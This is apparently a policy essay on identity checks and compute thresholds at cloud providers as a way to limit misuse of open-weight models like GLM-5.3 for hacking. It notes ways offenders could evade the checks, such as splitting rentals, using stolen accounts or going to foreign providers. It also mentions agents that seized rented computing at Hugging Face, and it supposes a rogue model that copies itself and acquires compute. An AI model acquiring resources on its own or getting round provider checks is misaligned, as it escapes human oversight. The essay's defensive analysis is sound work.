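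The history of banking suggests that rules like these need enforcement. Egan and Heim recount that American regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Some customers responded by splitting their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. AI developers could similarly stay below a computing threshold by dividing a large project among several providers. A novice with a downloaded model would not need to do this, because he would never use enough computing to come near the threshold.

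### Where the American rules stand

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a broader rule. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require American companies that rent out servers to verify the identity of all foreign customers, including those who use little computing or only a free trial. Providers would collect each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. They would also report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with hacking.

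Providers would collect the same details from Americans but would not have to verify them. The proposal would therefore do little about an untrained American who rented processors to attack a company. It might also miss a foreigner who posed as an American, and the department asked the public whether its list of details was enough to distinguish foreigners from Americans. Verification is limited to foreigners because the proposal's legal basis is a January 2021 presidential order about foreign hackers.

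The proposal also covers only services on which customers can run software they choose. It would probably not cover an inference provider that only lets customers send text to a model the provider has already installed, although that is the easiest way for a novice to use a large model.

The proposal seems to have stalled. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as not yet enacted in the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, though the entry relies on a copy from March 2025. Part of the proposal's legal basis has also been revoked. The White House's March notice, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), still lists the 2021 order but records the revocation of a 2023 order on AI, which had supported the proposed requirement to report large training runs. The department could presumably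 still finalize the part on identity checks.

The insurer's blog post *Agentic attacks can now be done at the price of a laptop* mentions know-your-customer rules among the barriers to renting the hardware for GLM-5.3. In the United States, such rules seem to be more a matter of individual company policy than of law. Providers and others told the Department of Commerce in 2021 that companies had no uniform practice but normally required an email address and a payment method.

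A different American rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it should stop people from getting around export restrictions by remotely using advanced chips in other countries. A briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that exporters now need a licence for chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is the combined power of about 760 H100 chips. GLM-5.3 runs on five to twenty of them, so the rule hardly affects someone who rents only enough chips for one attack.

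### Why rules for large training runs miss this problem

The revoked 2023 order required reports on training runs of more than 10^26 operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. Heim and colleagues estimate that such a run would keep around 60,000 H100s busy for 90 days. Using a finished model takes far less. For each token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for every parameter it uses:

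operations = 2 × active parameters × tokens

GLM-5.3 uses about 40 billion parameters for each token, which requires about 8 × 10^10 operations. AISI allows 100 million tokens for one attempt on its simulated company network, or about 8 × 10^18 operations. The threshold of 10^26 operations is 12.5 million times higher. At the rate Heim and colleagues assume, a person with ten H100s would need almost 1,500 years to reach it.

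Larger attacks would also use far less computing than the threshold. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox cost about $1,000 each in computing. If all of that had gone to renting H100s at $2.74 an hour, each attack would still have used about 350,000 times less computing than the threshold. If 700 agents, about as many as took part in the attack on Hugging Face, used 100 million tokens each, their total would still be 18,000 times below the threshold.

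A lower threshold would not solve this. At the same rate, one H100 does 8 × 10^18 operations in about ten hours, though it would take longer in practice because chips are usually less efficient when generating text. A threshold low enough to catch one intrusion attempt would therefore also catch many people who rent a single chip for a day or two. Measuring the amount of computing is a good way to find companies that train leading models, because hardly anyone else uses so much, but it cannot single out an attacker who uses no more than a small business does.

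### What a provider can see

Providers know a good deal about their customers without reading the customers' data. The table summarises what Heim and colleagues found in privacy policies and interviews with companies.

| Information | Do providers collect it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Type of hardware and hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
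| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, but the work would probably run more slowly |
| How hard each chip is working | Some do | Partly, but the work would probably run more slowly |
| Code, requests and replies | No | Already private by design |

Billing records and hardware measurements are hard to falsify, but providers can learn little about intent from them. A chip does the same kind of arithmetic whether the model is repairing a server or breaking into one. Both jobs involve many short bursts of work, with pauses while the model waits for a tool, and both may run all night.

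Software can recognise some kinds of work from such measurements. In one study that Heim and colleagues review, a program distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. It would probably do worse with real customers, because researchers in this field have mostly tested on jobs they ran themselves in standardised conditions. Knowing the type of model also would not show what it was working on.

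Outbound traffic is a better clue. An agent that tries passwords on thousands of strangers' login pages makes connections that an office assistant would not need. Security testers make similar connections with their clients' permission, so a provider would have to ask the customer before drawing a conclusion. The model and the agent's tools may also run on different machines, in which case the company supplying the AI chips sees little more than encrypted text, while the attack comes from an ordinary cheap server, perhaps at another company. A rule that covers only AI chips would miss that server, but the Department of Commerce's proposal includes ordinary servers.

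Network traffic would reveal even less about biological misuse than about cyberattacks. A person who asks a model how to grow a virus is not attacking anyone's computer, so the provider sees only that someone is running a model.

Some newer chips can prove facts about a job to the provider while keeping the customer's data secret. Heim and colleagues hope customers could use this to show which data they trained a model on or which safety tests they ran. The technique was unproven in everyday use when they wrote. It might one day confirm that a customer is running an unaltered model with its refusal training intact, but it would not reveal what the customer was asking the model to do.

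### Checks at sign-up and action after complaints

A provider can check customers when they sign up, before they do any harm, but an untrained person with a real name, a valid card and no criminal record looks like any other new customer. The check can still catch people on sanctions lists and may deter those who don't want to give their name.

Complaints provide better evidence. The victim of an attack can often see which internet address it came from and report it to the company that controls the address. The company can then look up which customer was using the address, without reading anyone's data or questioning customers who have done nothing suspicious. However, this depends on a victim noticing the attack, so complaints are nearly useless against someone still planning a biological attack.

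Complaints may also come too late. In July, according to the insurer's post, OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to get from a single foothold at Hugging Face to full control of several groups of its machines. Before a provider can act on a complaint, someone has to notice the attack, trace it and report it. Closing the account then achieves little if the customer can open another one straight away. The Department of Commerce gave this as a reason for its proposal, saying that hackers can quickly move to replacement servers after an attack.

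Complaints and identity checks work better together. A complaint identifies the account, and a verified identity makes it harder for the customer to return under another name. The verified identity also gives investigators a starting point.

Investigators can still learn much less from rental records than from a closed-model company's logs. Saxe points out in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that such logs can expose an attacker's methods, goals and targets. A rental record shows who paid and when, but it may not show what the agent did if the customer deletes the agent's files.

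### Gaps in the coverage

Egan and Heim's proposal can rely on a small number of providers because few companies can host a very large training run, but far more can supply ten chips. Some marketplaces also let the owners of spare machines rent them to strangers, which raises the question of whether the marketplace or the owner should check the customer. The Department of Commerce would count American resellers as providers and let them adopt the identity programme of the company whose services they resell, but a single careless provider could still serve the people whom all the others refuse.

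Customers can also rent computing abroad. The American proposal covers foreign resellers of American services but not the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Some commenters warned the department that restrictions would drive foreign customers to providers based in other countries. Heim and colleagues think their scheme would work only if many countries adopted it. They worry about AI companies moving abroad, but an individual can switch to a foreign provider much more easily, because ten chips are easier to find than tens of thousands.

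Criminals can use stolen accounts to get past sign-up checks at computing providers too, so providers have to keep checking users after sign-up, for example by asking for new proof of identity when an account's use suddenly changes.

People who run a small model on a laptop do not need a computing provider. Others may buy access to a model from a criminal service. Saxe predicted an underground trade in access to open-weight models, like the existing trades in malware and stolen passwords. The computing provider would then see only the service, but closing its account could cut off all its novice users at once, which is a good reason for providers to look more closely at customers who resell access.

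### Agents as customers

An AI agent with a payment method could rent a server itself. Egan and Heim raise the more extreme possibility of a model that spreads like a computer worm and seeks more computing to copy itself. They suggest making sure that whoever obtains computing is a legitimate legal entity, so that a rogue AI system cannot acquire it alone.

A provider could accept a form that an agent had filled in, as long as a verified person or company was responsible for the account. This might stop an agent acting on its own, but it would not stop a malicious user who verified his own identity and then let his agent rent whatever it needed.

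Agents could also widen existing gaps. An agent refused by one company can apply to dozens of others much faster than a person could. Providers could warn one another about such applicants, but Egan and Heim note that American competition law may restrict what rival companies share. An agent may not need to apply at all if it can take over computing that someone else has rented, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

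### The cost to everyone else

The Department of Commerce estimated that its proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 American companies. The range is wide because nobody knew how many of the country's 1,812 telecommunications resellers, nearly all of them small, also resold computing. The department's figures for learning about the rule, writing an identity programme, checking new customers and keeping the programme up to date add up to about $20,000 to $90,000 per company in the first year. That might be a noticeable expense for a firm with a few dozen machines, but hardly for a large cloud company.

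The department expected each check to take about 20 minutes of a manager's time and cost $39. That is trivial for a customer who spends thousands of dollars, but it is 14 times the price of renting one H100 for an hour. Automation would presumably make the checks cheaper. Without it, providers might turn away students, hobbyists and independent researchers because they bring in too little money.

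Privacy risks also grow as the rules reach smaller customers. Heim and colleagues defend their scheme partly by arguing that it concerns a few large companies, whose data European privacy law protects less strictly than personal data. A scheme designed to catch novices would have to collect personal details from many individuals, and those records would attract thieves. The Department of Commerce limited this risk somewhat by leaving out national identification numbers, which it considered burdensome and unnecessary.

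The proposal would also let the department restrict accounts for customers from an entire country if many people there used American servers for attacks. That could be effective against a country that shelters criminals, but it would also restrict honest researchers and companies there.

### Whom the checks might stop

Some commenters told the Department of Commerce that the rule would be ineffective because malicious hackers are clever enough to avoid identity checks. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, supported the goal in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but also expected the proposed measures to be ineffective. The commenters' objection is convincing for state groups and professional criminals, who have money, contacts and practice, but weaker for beginners, who may not know where to get a stolen account.

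The checks would most plausibly stop someone who has no criminal contacts, needs a model too large for their own computer, and wants to run it themselves to avoid an inference provider's screening. Someone acting on a grudge or a sudden impulse might fit that description, but none of the offenders in the case reports clearly does. Several used closed models, which didn't require them to rent AI chips, and the man in the OALABS case worked from somebody else's server. The number of people who fit the description may grow now that the best open-weight models can do more of an attack by themselves.

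Identity checks would do more to help catch careless offenders than to prevent their first attack. The man who asked Claude to improve his CV would probably not have worried much about such a check, but if he had rented a server in his own name, investigators might have found him sooner through the provider's records.

Both research proposals rest on reasoning and on the example of banks, and neither includes a test of whether checks deter people who want to misuse a model. A large provider could test this by applying stricter checks to a random half of its new customers and comparing the number of abuse complaints about each half. Fewer complaints about the more strictly checked half would show that the checks kept some offenders off the provider's machines, but the provider could not tell how many of them had rented elsewhere.
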